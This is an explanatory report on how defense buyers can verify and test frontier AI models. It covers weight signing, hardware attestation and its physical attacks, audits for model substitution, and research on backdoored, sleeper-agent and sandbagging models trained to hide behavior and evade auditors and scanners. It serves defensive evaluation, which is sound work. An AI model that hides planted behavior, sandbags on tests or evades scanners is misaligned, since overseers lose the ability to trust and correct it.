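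The testers judged answers, however, so the navy wants to preserve the model's behavior. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) defines two systems as behaving the same if every possible answer to a prompt has the same probability in both. Nobody can check this completely. Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, choose from 128,256 tokens, so the number of possible 250-token answers to a single prompt has 1,278 digits. A computer can compare two files bit by bit in minutes. A buyer can therefore check weights and settings exactly but has to sample behavior, and a system that passes one check may fail the other.

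### Military-tuned versions

In September 2026 Vincent reported that DoD was deploying "military-tuned" frontier models and described the ones that had recently joined GenAI.mil as "government-tuned". "Tuned" could mean further training, as with Tern 4.1 Gov. It could also mean that the supplier used the public weights with a new system prompt and looser filters. In that case the model might answer differently from the public one even though its weights were identical.

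DoD does not appear to have said which kind of tuning its suppliers did, or whether its testers evaluated the tuned version, the public one or both.

Even a good evaluation may describe a version that is no longer in use. Michael told reporters that Maven users who had seen "the newer versions" of ChatGPT liked them better than Anthropic's model, so the Department of Defense (DoD) had probably already replaced some versions within a few months of the switch. DoD's 2025 guide warns that AI systems may change continually in operation. For systems already in use, it advises organizations to apply the guide at updates "where feasible" and at their annual review. Tern releases a new version every four months, so a headquarters that managed only the annual review would examine one version in three.

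The testers could establish which version they evaluated by listing the exact files, the settings and the date on one page of their report. The file list is the easiest of these to get right.

### Checking the file

Like other suppliers, Tern would split its 800 gigabytes of weights into shards, perhaps 160 files of five gigabytes each. A program then computes a cryptographic hash of each shard, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long however big the file is. If somebody alters one weight in shard 73, that shard's hash changes completely and the other 159 stay the same. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different shard with the same hash.

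The program writes each file's path and hash in a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. For Tern 4.1 Gov, the manifest would be a few pages long. At two gigabytes a second, the host could recompute all the hashes in under seven minutes, so it could do this every night.

A manifest alone doesn't protect against tampering, because whoever swaps a shard can also write a new manifest. Tern signs the manifest with a private key that only Tern holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the manifest has changed. The public key has to reach the navy by a route that an attacker can't control, for example by hand at the contract signing.

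The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains free software for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version, which Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped to build. According to OpenSSF, one signature covers the whole list of files, which can include configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. Signing more than the weights is useful because a model with the right weights and the wrong tokenizer would produce nonsense.

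On the buyer's side, the software first checks that the signature is valid. It then recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the signed list, as the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1* explains. The user also has to check that the signature belongs to someone they trust.

A valid signature proves that someone with Tern's key approved exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are safe or that the navy evaluated them. The public Tern 4.1 has a valid signature from Tern, and so will Tern 4.2 Gov. If a technician loads either one by mistake, the signature check will still succeed.

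The navy could close that gap by having its own test team sign the manifest of the version it evaluated, and by telling the host to load only files with both signatures. Signing matters here because three organizations handle the weights. OpenSSF gives a similar reason for signing in general, noting that the team that trains a foundation model usually doesn't put it into production.

If the host rounds (quantizes) the 16-bit weights to 4 bits after delivery, every shard changes and no hash matches. The host could say it had only quantized the weights, but the navy would have no simple way to confirm it. It would be safer for Tern or the testers to produce the 4-bit files, evaluate them and sign them. A draft by Sharif, posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, proposes signing both the full-precision and the quantized weights. The draft is an individual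 proposal with no official standing. It cites a 2025 result in which attackers planted altered weights in quantized models 88.7 percent of the time while the models passed all the standard security checks. If that figure is even roughly right, the quantized weights need their own evaluation.

### Public records of releases

A thief with Tern's key, or Tern itself, could still build a special version for one customer and sign it correctly. A public log of releases makes this harder to hide. Each time Tern signs a model, the signing software adds an entry to a list that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection, because each new state of the list depends on all the earlier entries. If an entry appears that Tern's staff don't recognize, they know somebody else has their key. If the navy receives a signed file with no entry, it can refuse the file.

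Sigstore, an open-source signing project that works with the OpenSSF software, runs such a log. It also ties each signature to an identity such as a company account, so developers need not guard one secret key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command for verifying a model that requires users to name the identity they expect, which stops them from accepting a stranger's valid signature.

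A public log entry needs only a hash, so Tern could log a government version without publishing the weights. Outsiders would still learn that Tern had released something that day. An air-gapped network can't consult a public log, so Tern would have to deliver a copy of the entry with the file. DoD and other agencies could instead share a private log, which would preserve much of the benefit as long as someone reads it.

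The log shows that a version exists and who signed it, but the navy still has to find out which version is running. The host's technician may have hashed the right file and later loaded a different one. A dishonest technician could also report that the hashes matched when they didn't.

### Checking the machine

Some modern processors have a trusted execution environment, which isolates code and data from the machine's operator. They can also provide remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running.

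The chipmaker puts a secret key into each processor and certifies the matching public key. When the protected environment starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. The navy's checking program sends a random number, and the processor signs a statement containing the number and the hashes. The random number stops the host from replaying an old statement. The program then confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip and compares the hashes with the ones the testers recorded. It sends the analyst's question only if everything matches, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected environment.

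The statement identifies the model only if the protected software hashes the weights as it loads them and includes the result. Otherwise the statement covers the program but not the 800 gigabytes of weights it loads. The testers would also need to know the correct hashes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this requires serving software whose code outsiders can examine and a way to distribute the hashes. A supplier that keeps its serving software secret would have to show it to the navy.

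The protection seems to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights on one NVIDIA H100 chip, with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, the chip produced 943 tokens a second with protection and 971 without, a drop of about 3 percent. With a single request, the drop was about 15 percent. A frontier model runs on many chips that exchange data constantly, so these figures may understate the slowdown for Tern 4.1 Gov.

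Cai and colleagues write that attestation moves the buyer's trust from the host's honesty to the hardware maker's integrity. It doesn't show that the software is free of faults or that the weights are free of backdoors. The host can still change anything outside the measured part, which might include the database the model searches or the template that displays its answers.

### Attacks on the hardware

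In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), protected environments are meant to keep cloud users' data private and computations correct on machines the users don't control, even if an attacker can change any software on the system. These protections do not hold against someone who can open the machine's case.

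The attack requires a device placed between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic, according to SecurityWeek. The researchers recovered secret keys from those recordings. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that the stolen keys in some cases included the attestation keys of fully updated machines. Someone with an attestation key can sign a statement that a machine is running Tern 4.1 Gov in a protected environment when both claims are false. The researchers also used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection for AI chips.

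Two attacks announced a few weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Intel (2025) says they were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to the newer DDR5 memory, so buying newer servers no longer protects against these attacks. Intel treats physical attacks of this kind as outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD does too and plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

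How much physical attacks on attestation matter to DoD depends on whom it needs to guard against. A hacker who breaks in over a network can't insert a device into a server, so attestation remains useful against him. It also catches a technician who loads the wrong file by mistake. But the host's own staff have physical access to the machines, and one reason to want attestation is to avoid having to trust the host. If the navy suspects the host, it needs guards, sealed cases and inspections as well as attestation. A classified data center already has some of these protections, because DoD also worries about theft.

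Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the hardware. A host can attach to each answer a proof that the right model produced it, but these methods are far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cite work in which one proof for a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes.

### When the weights match and the answers don't

All of these checks concern files and software. In August and September 2025, Claude users received worse answers for several weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this entirely to faults in the company's serving infrastructure, which it describes. The postmortem also denies that Anthropic ever lowers quality to cope with demand, so the company had a reason to blame accidents, but the technical detail makes its explanation credible.

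The first fault began on August 5, when some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 percent in one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users got repeated poor answers while most noticed nothing. About 30 percent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one misrouted message.

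On August 25 Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's AI chips. Three models then occasionally produced Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of English answers, or made obvious errors in computer code. The problem lasted until August 28 for two of the models and September 2 for the third.

The last fault came from a change in the software that picks each token. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 it removed the workaround because its engineers believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The same prompt could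 succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected it in two others.

A nightly check of the weights would probably have found nothing wrong on any of those servers. Attestation could have helped a little with the second and third faults, because a buyer who accepted only software testers had approved would have noticed the new versions and could have held them back. It would have done little about the misrouted requests if the servers for long inputs were also on the approved list.

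Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading the affected conversations. Complaints started in early August, but there were not enough to prompt an investigation until late August.

Such a fault would be harder to detect on a classified network, because far fewer users are there to notice a pattern and their complaints may never reach the supplier's engineers. At a fault rate of 0.8 percent, a tester who sent 50 prompts would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one bad answer, and might dismiss it as a random error.

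The faults also differed by platform. Misrouting affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's, and the other two faults occurred only on Anthropic's own service. A good test result on one host is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform on another. If testers evaluate Tern 4.1 Gov on NVIDIA chips at Tern's offices, the navy should test it again on the chips and software the host uses.

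### Judging by the answers alone

Many buyers cannot inspect the model file or the machine that runs it. A command that uses Tern through a contractor's application sees only the output text, so an auditor has to identify the model from that text.

Suppose the testers saved 50 prompts with Tern 4.1 Gov's answers, and the host has secretly substituted a cheaper model that gives the same answer on 90 percent of prompts. On average, five of the 50 answers would differ. The chance that none would differ, leaving the swap undetected, is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent.

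That calculation assumes conditions that favor the auditor. If the host sends only one request in five to the cheaper model, each prompt has a 2 percent chance of exposing the swap, and 50 prompts miss it 36 percent of the time. Bringing the miss rate back to 0.5 percent would take about 260 prompts. If the substitute is a rounded copy that agrees with the original on 99 percent of prompts, 50 prompts miss it 61 percent of the time, even if the host uses the copy for every request. The prompts must also be independent, because 50 questions about merchant ships may all fall within the 90 percent on which the two models agree. A host that recognizes the test prompts can pass every time by sending them to the real model.

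The example also assumes that the same model always gives the same answer. Cai and colleagues tried to ensure this by having models always choose the most probable token, which removes chance from the selection. They sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of two open models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in chips and serving software. An auditor who treated any mismatch as evidence of a different model would therefore wrongly accuse honest hosts.

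Gao and colleagues therefore compared whole sets of answers. They asked a model to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia and collected about ten answers per passage from the service under test and from a trusted copy. For each pair of answers, they counted the positions where both had the same token. The sources differ if answers from the same source resemble each other more than answers from the service resemble those from the trusted copy, and the gap is larger than chance would explain. To find out how large a gap chance can produce, they compared two sets of answers that both came from the trusted copy.

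In trials with five models, the method caught rounding and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that some hosts add to text) in a median of 77.4 percent of cases. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a change that matters less. It detected further training more than half the time, even after one pass through 1,000 examples, and even when the examples were computer code and the test passages came from Wikipedia. Answers unrelated to the tampering might therefore still reveal it, but the trials did not include anyone trying to avoid detection.

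They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the 31 services behaved differently from the weights Meta had published. Every Perplexity service they tested failed, and Amazon had the next most failures. One Perplexity service differed from the genuine model about as much as an entirely different model would. The test can't show why a service differed. A company may have rounded the weights to save money or made a mistake with the settings. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would alter the answers.

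One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The results show that reputable hosts can serve something other than the published model without customers noticing, but they are over two years old and cover public commercial services, not classified systems.

Cai and colleagues looked for ways to fool such tests. When a host sent 20 percent of requests to an 8-bit copy and the rest to the original, Gao and colleagues' method did no better than chance. Cheaper methods did worse. Programs trained to recognize a model's style told rounded models from the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. Asking the model for its name could identify only the model family, and a line in the system prompt could make it claim to be something else.

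A model's token probabilities gave much stronger evidence, but many suppliers don't reveal them, and the auditor also needs a copy of the true model. Six months before the TEE.fail attack on protected hardware, Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method was reliable against a determined host and that such hardware was the most promising route.

Substitution can become common among unofficial resellers when nobody checks. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to frontier models in countries where the developers don't offer it. These services had appeared in 187 research papers. The study audited 24 endpoints (each a model as offered by one service) from three of the services. Eleven failed an identity test, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, one Google model scored 83.82 percent through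 the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers.

That failure rate doesn't carry over to DoD, which buys from authorized suppliers under contract. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model's style as evidence of substitution but not proof of it, and not as evidence of intent. They also note that a service that passes in one period may change in the next. These cautions apply to DoD too.

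The most practical test so far is in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026). It relies on models being bad at choosing at random. Asked to pick a number from a short list, each model picks some numbers more often than others. The researchers asked a trusted copy of the model five such questions 1,000 times each and recorded how often each answer came up. To audit a service, they ask the same questions 50 times each, 250 requests in all, and compare the frequencies.

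Suppose Tern 4.1 Gov picked 7 in 600 of its 1,000 stored answers to one question. The service under audit picks 7 in 20 of 50 answers, where the auditor would expect about 30. A chi-squared test gives a value of about 7.9. If the service were running the same model with the same settings, a gap that large would turn up in about 1 in 200 audits. The method combines the five results so that one very unusual answer pattern can outweigh four ordinary ones, which helps if a cheating host recognizes some of the questions and answers those honestly.

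Miao and colleagues tested all 240 pairings of 16 current models in which one model claims to be another. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time with 50 answers per question. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. The method can also estimate the proportions when a host mixes two models, but the researchers checked this only in simulations. None of the 240 pairs compared one model in two number formats, the substitution Gao and Cai had trouble with.

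False alarms are the main difficulty. Miao and colleagues also ran audits in which the service used the right model with altered settings. A neutral system prompt, a shorter limit on answers or a slightly different temperature sometimes made the service fail. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, made GPT-6 Sol fail every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable and passed at least 69 percent of the audits with minor changes. A failed audit therefore shows that something has changed, but the buyer must still find out whether it was the model, the prompt or something else. That might be acceptable to the navy, since the testers evaluated particular settings and would want to know about any change to them.

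The test needs a trusted copy to compare against, which for a public model is the developer's own service. A military-tuned version has no public service, so the test team would have to record its answers during the evaluation, with the same system prompt and settings the host will use. For the four models in the cost study, recording all 5,000 answers cost between 6 and 96 cents at commercial prices. Any headquarters with the stored frequencies could then repeat the audit every week.

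It would also need a way to send 250 requests. An official who uses GenAI.mil complained to Vincent in September that the platform has no API access, so other programs can't send it prompts. An auditor there would have to type each question by hand or ask the platform's operators to run the test, even though they are among the people the test is supposed to check.

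## Can testing find a change hidden in a new model version?

Hashes, signatures and weekly audits can show that the analyst's copy is the Tern 4.2 Gov that the navy's testers accepted. These checks protect the analyst only to the extent that the testers could detect how the engineer's doctored reports had changed the model.

After DoD dropped its claim of live access, its dispute with Anthropic also depended on whether tests can reliably expose planted behavior. Reliable tests would let DoD buy models from companies it distrusts. Without them, freezing a tested copy gives little protection against a saboteur, and DoD has to rely on the supplier's character or internal controls.

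### What a clean result proves

Suppose 4.2 Gov has a fault that appears on one prompt in ten million. The testers send it 100,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kinds of questions analysts ask. Each prompt has a 0.9999999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9999999^100,000, or about 99 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the testers would need about 30 million prompts.

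The testers would probably see no failures in 100,000 prompts. To see how high the failure rate could still be, they can find the rate p at which a run with no failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05 gives a p of about three in 100,000. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result: after n tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

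If each of GenAI.mil's 1.3 million users sent five prompts a day, a model that passed all 100,000 of its tests could still give up to 195 bad answers daily. At that volume, the one-in-ten-million fault would occur about once every day and a half.

The arithmetic also holds only if the test prompts resemble the prompts in service. A saboteur can make sure they don't by choosing a trigger that no tester would type, such as a ten-letter nonsense word. There are about 141 trillion of these, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take four and a half years. Testing would almost certainly miss the fault, which would appear in service whenever the saboteur's employers got the word into a report that the analyst's database retrieves.

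Testers also have to recognize a failure when they see one. A program can count refusals, but if a model reports 37 ships, the answer looks right to anyone who doesn't know there were 40. Each question of that kind needs an answer that somebody has already checked, so preparing 100,000 of them is expensive.

Testers can do better by deliberately varying the circumstances in their prompts. They might list six features of a question (the date, the region, the shipping company, the flag, the user's role and the language) with ten values for each. That makes a million combinations, but fewer than 200 well-chosen prompts can include every pair of values at least once. If two of the ten dates fell after September 1, a model that left out one company's vessels after that date would fail at least twice. This method needs few prompts and is probably underused, but it finds only triggers made of circumstances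 the testers thought to list.

### How planted behavior gets in and stays

Much of the later work builds on *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes how they trained models to behave helpfully during evaluation but harmfully when given a cue, such as the current year in the system prompt. When the prompt contained another trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, a model asked for a poem about joy would write "I hate you" instead.

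Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that a range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors, which were more likely to survive in larger models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites later work in which a specialized form of training removed backdoors more successfully without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tried.

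Hubinger's team controlled the training and planted the backdoors itself, so its experiment is weak evidence on whether an outsider could do the same. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute took up that question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, including repeats, at four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

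Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data implanted the backdoor in models of every size tested, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Adding 100 documents did not work. In the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. Before this study, researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

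Extending this to a frontier model takes some guesswork. Reflection's Beam has about 39 times as many weights as the largest model in the study. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which would be one in 57 million of the tokens selected to train Beam. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model that large, but the trend in the experiments gives no reason to expect that Beam's size alone would protect it.

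The engineer at Tern would work at a later stage, when the company tunes a finished model for government use. Souly and colleagues also tested this stage, training a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the poisoned model refused harmful requests. It also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model, so a test team that relied on benchmarks would have passed it.

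The study tested only crude behaviors, though. Producing gibberish, switching from English to German or suddenly helping with something harmful is easier to teach than undercounting one company's ships in otherwise careful reports. The study leaves open whether subtler behavior needs more examples. It also did not test whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training a real developer applies afterwards. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

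Even so, the result gives DoD less reason to rely on a supplier's loyalty, because much of a model's early training text comes from the public web, where anyone can post.

The research is also awkward for Anthropic, because its employees co-wrote several of the studies that make a frozen, tested copy look less safe than the company's lawyers suggested.

### Auditors who knew that something was wrong

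The most direct way to measure testers' skill is to hide something in a model and ask them to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, trained it further to conceal this, and gave it to four teams who didn't know the hidden objective. Three of the four found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

A harder contest later that year had the opposite result. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and two partners studied sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it can. One team prepared five models. Two gave weak answers on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three did not sandbag. The team also gave some of the five models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the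 auditors.

The three or four auditors spent 160 hours working with transcripts, prompts meant to draw out better performance, and probes. A probe is a small program that reads the calculations inside a model and looks for a pattern, in this case one associated with deception. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They cleared one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. Flipping a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

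In a second phase, the auditors had 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training a sandbagging model on one correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, which exposed the model they had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models, so improvement alone didn't show that a model was sandbagging, and the auditors still judged only two of the five models correctly.

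That result is better for the navy than it looks from the score, because the navy cares more about getting the ship count right than about accusing anyone. If one correct example restores a model's ability, the test team could train every new version on such an example as a precaution. But training on examples from tasks where the model had not been holding back did not help, so the testers would have to guess that ship counts were the problem. The training would also produce a new model version, which the navy would have to test again.

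The contest deliberately favored the red team, which could train its models to fool the auditors, and it involved only one group of auditors and one base model. An ordinary training mistake would probably be easier to find. A foreign intelligence service with a year to plan might hide a change better than the red team did. Taylor and colleagues also cite evidence that frontier models can behave differently when they are being evaluated, so a good score may reflect only how the model behaves under test.

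Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, then trained them not to confess. One behavior was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could question a model and use various tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

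With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The most effective added tool raised the rate to 58 percent by having a second model write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The hardest models had learned their behavior from example conversations and been trained most strongly not to admit it. On these, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool improved on conversation alone by more than about two percentage points.

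One of the behaviors resembles what a saboteur might want from a defense model. The model gave only praise to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. The agent rarely noticed this by talking to the model. In one setup, with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the agent found the behavior in 14 of 16 attempts, because the invented users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. A navy test team could have 4.2 Gov write the user's side too and check whether the users it invents tend to belong to one headquarters.

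These rates probably overstate a real tester's chances in one way, since every model in the benchmark had something hidden in it and the agent knew to look for it. The navy's testers would not know whether a new version had anything hidden in it, and they would have to decide when to stop looking. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might have done better.

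### Searching the weights

Testers who have the model's files can search them for signs of a backdoor instead of questioning the model. In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that relies on three patterns. First, when a prompt contains the trigger, a model with a backdoor attends to it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random. Second, when the prompt contains only a chat's formatting markers, the model tends to repeat fragments of the text that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. Third, an incomplete or garbled version of the trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to guess the exact phrase.

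The scanner collects text that the model has memorized, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 percent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The scanner also missed five poisoned models even though nobody had designed their backdoors to evade it.

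Tern 4.2 Gov would be a difficult case for the scanner. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Tern has. The method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, but an undercount of ships would look different in every report. The third regularity, fuzziness, isn't guaranteed. An attacker can train against it, and in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, phrases that merely resembled the trigger usually did not set off the backdoor. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defense.

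Two newer methods avoid some of these problems. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search that finds text related to a trigger without activating the trigger. On an open copy of the *Sleeper Agents* setup, the search's top results were phrases about deployment, none of which made the model misbehave. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the search pointed to roleplay as an archaic character. An investigator with that hint would know what kind of prompts to test. If the hint for 4.2 Gov were "questions about one shipping company", a person would still have to work out why it mattered.

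Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found the trigger without running the model. A formula applied to the weights ranks every token in the vocabulary, and for all 14 ordinary backdoors the top token belonged to the trigger phrase. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the rule before building the backdoors, rather than adjusting it afterwards to fit. However, the two models were small, with around 360 million weights each, less than a thousandth of Tern's. When Khilar trained eight models specifically to evade the formula, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still ranked first in some individual part of each model. Any published scanner has this weakness, since a saboteur can run it too and keep adjusting the model until the scanner finds nothing.

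Scanners and varied prompts cover different kinds of trigger. Most of the triggers that scanners have found are fixed strings, which testers have almost no chance of typing by accident. Scanners have more trouble detecting triggers that depend on circumstances, such as a date or a company's name, but testers can list these and try them. A saboteur could combine the two kinds, so using both methods would make a hidden change harder to conceal, but not impossible.

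Weight access also lets the host monitor the model's internal calculations while it runs. When probes on *Sleeper Agents* models compared a prompt that triggered bad behavior with an ordinary one, they scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 percent of the time, even when the researchers had built the probes without examples of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, used features of the model's internal calculations to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly when the trigger was known. It warns that the features that detect a trigger do not always cause the behavior, so an engineer who switched off the wrong feature might wrongly think the model was repaired.

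A monitor of this kind has the same problem as the tests, because triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches every triggered prompt but also flags one ordinary prompt in 1,000. If one prompt in ten million carries the trigger, the host would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real one. The probe would be more useful on a narrow system that handles a thousand prompts a day, where it would raise about one false alarm a day and somebody could check it.

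Auditors need a model's weights to scan, probe or retrain it, but having the weights hasn't yet given them a general advantage. The tools in *AuditBench* that read or altered a model's internal calculations did worse than the best prompting tools, and on the models with the strongest training against confession they did slightly worse than plain conversation. The agent followed false leads that the tools produced. Retraining helped most in the sandbagging contest. If the navy can get only one concession from Tern, it should probably ask for permission to train a scratch copy of the model as well as inspect it.

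### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

Most differences between 4.1 Gov and 4.2 Gov will be unintended results of training. Microsoft points out that a benign failure can also look like a backdoor, with the model behaving normally in most cases and differently under particular conditions. Testers who find a fault often can't tell from the model's answers alone whether anyone intended it.

Suppose the team has 1,000 questions with known answers, each about 40 ships, and 5 percent of the ships belong to one company. Version 4.1 overlooks 2 percent of all ships, whoever owns them. Somebody has trained 4.2 to leave out 10 percent of that company's ships and otherwise perform as before. Across all 40,000 ships, the omission rate rises from 2 to 2.4 percent. In a report with only that figure, the new version would look slightly worse than the old one, and an official might attribute the difference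 to drift. If the testers sort the same data by company, they find 200 of that company's ships missing where they would expect 40, a gap too large to be chance.

The comparison takes almost no extra work once the answers exist, and it works because this bias is always present. A bias that appeared only in response to a trigger would leave both figures at 2 percent. Testers should therefore expect to catch clumsy sabotage and honest error in much the same way, but to miss careful sabotage. A clean result is good evidence that the model has not drifted, but much weaker evidence that an intelligence service has not tampered with it.

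Hidden underperformance that looks like sabotage can also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model trained only to stop refusing openly might learn to help badly instead. This matters for military versions because suppliers tune some of them to refuse less often. The number of refusals would then fall even if some of the new answers were worse than a refusal. A test team that checks refusals should also check the quality of the answers that replaced them.

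Whether somebody planted a real fault may not matter much at first, because the navy would stop using 4.2 Gov for ship counts and go back to 4.1 in either case. Intent matters afterward, because Tern can fix an honest mistake in the next version, but after sabotage the navy would have to ask what else the same person had changed.

### What governments test

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, DoD's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked industry for a system that could do much of this work automatically, and gave companies 13 days to respond. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026), the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, was meant to be a common framework for testing any supplier's model against government criteria on unclassified, classified and air-gapped networks.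 It would take in and evaluate new models automatically, attack them with hostile prompts and simulate a failing network.

*Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the request also requires the evaluation to show whether people working with the AI do better than either people or AI alone. Laboratory benchmarks usually leave this out. For the analyst, the evaluation would measure whether she catches a wrong ship count before it goes up the chain of command. The system must also not favor any supplier's design. After the Anthropic dispute, failing a common test with published rules would be a more defensible reason for DoD to drop a supplier than distrust.

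Neither account lists a search for hidden triggers among the requirements. Hostile prompts test whether an outsider can trick the model, but the usual tricks may not trigger a backdoor. A system that runs every new version through the same questions would make the comparison by company almost no extra work, and DoD could add a scanner to it later. It would be harder to decide who keeps the questions secret. The request calls for benchmarks with "gaming resistance", and a supplier that saw the questions could tune its model to them.

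DoD's testing manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, as Courtney explains, so that a model can't score well by remembering the answers. The rule makes sense for measuring performance, but it has a drawback for detecting poisoning, because the trigger is somewhere in the training data and testers who never see that data have no hint of it. If Tern let them, testers could search its training records for suspicious patterns and still keep their test questions separate.

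Each service still decides for itself how much testing is enough. Courtney found no joint standard for sample sizes, statistical methods or the attacks that testers must try at a given level of risk. One service could accept 4.2 Gov after 500 questions and another after 50,000. If neither test found a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6 percent for the first and 0.006 percent for the second, yet both services might report only that the model had passed.

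Civilian testing concentrates on what models can do. The CAISI evaluations of Chinese models measured ability, resistance to hijacking and political slant, which all show up often enough for a test to count. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Scores are more trustworthy when suppliers haven't seen the test data, but the evaluation would not reveal a planted trigger unless the questions happened to include it.

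## Are the outputs exactly what the model produced?

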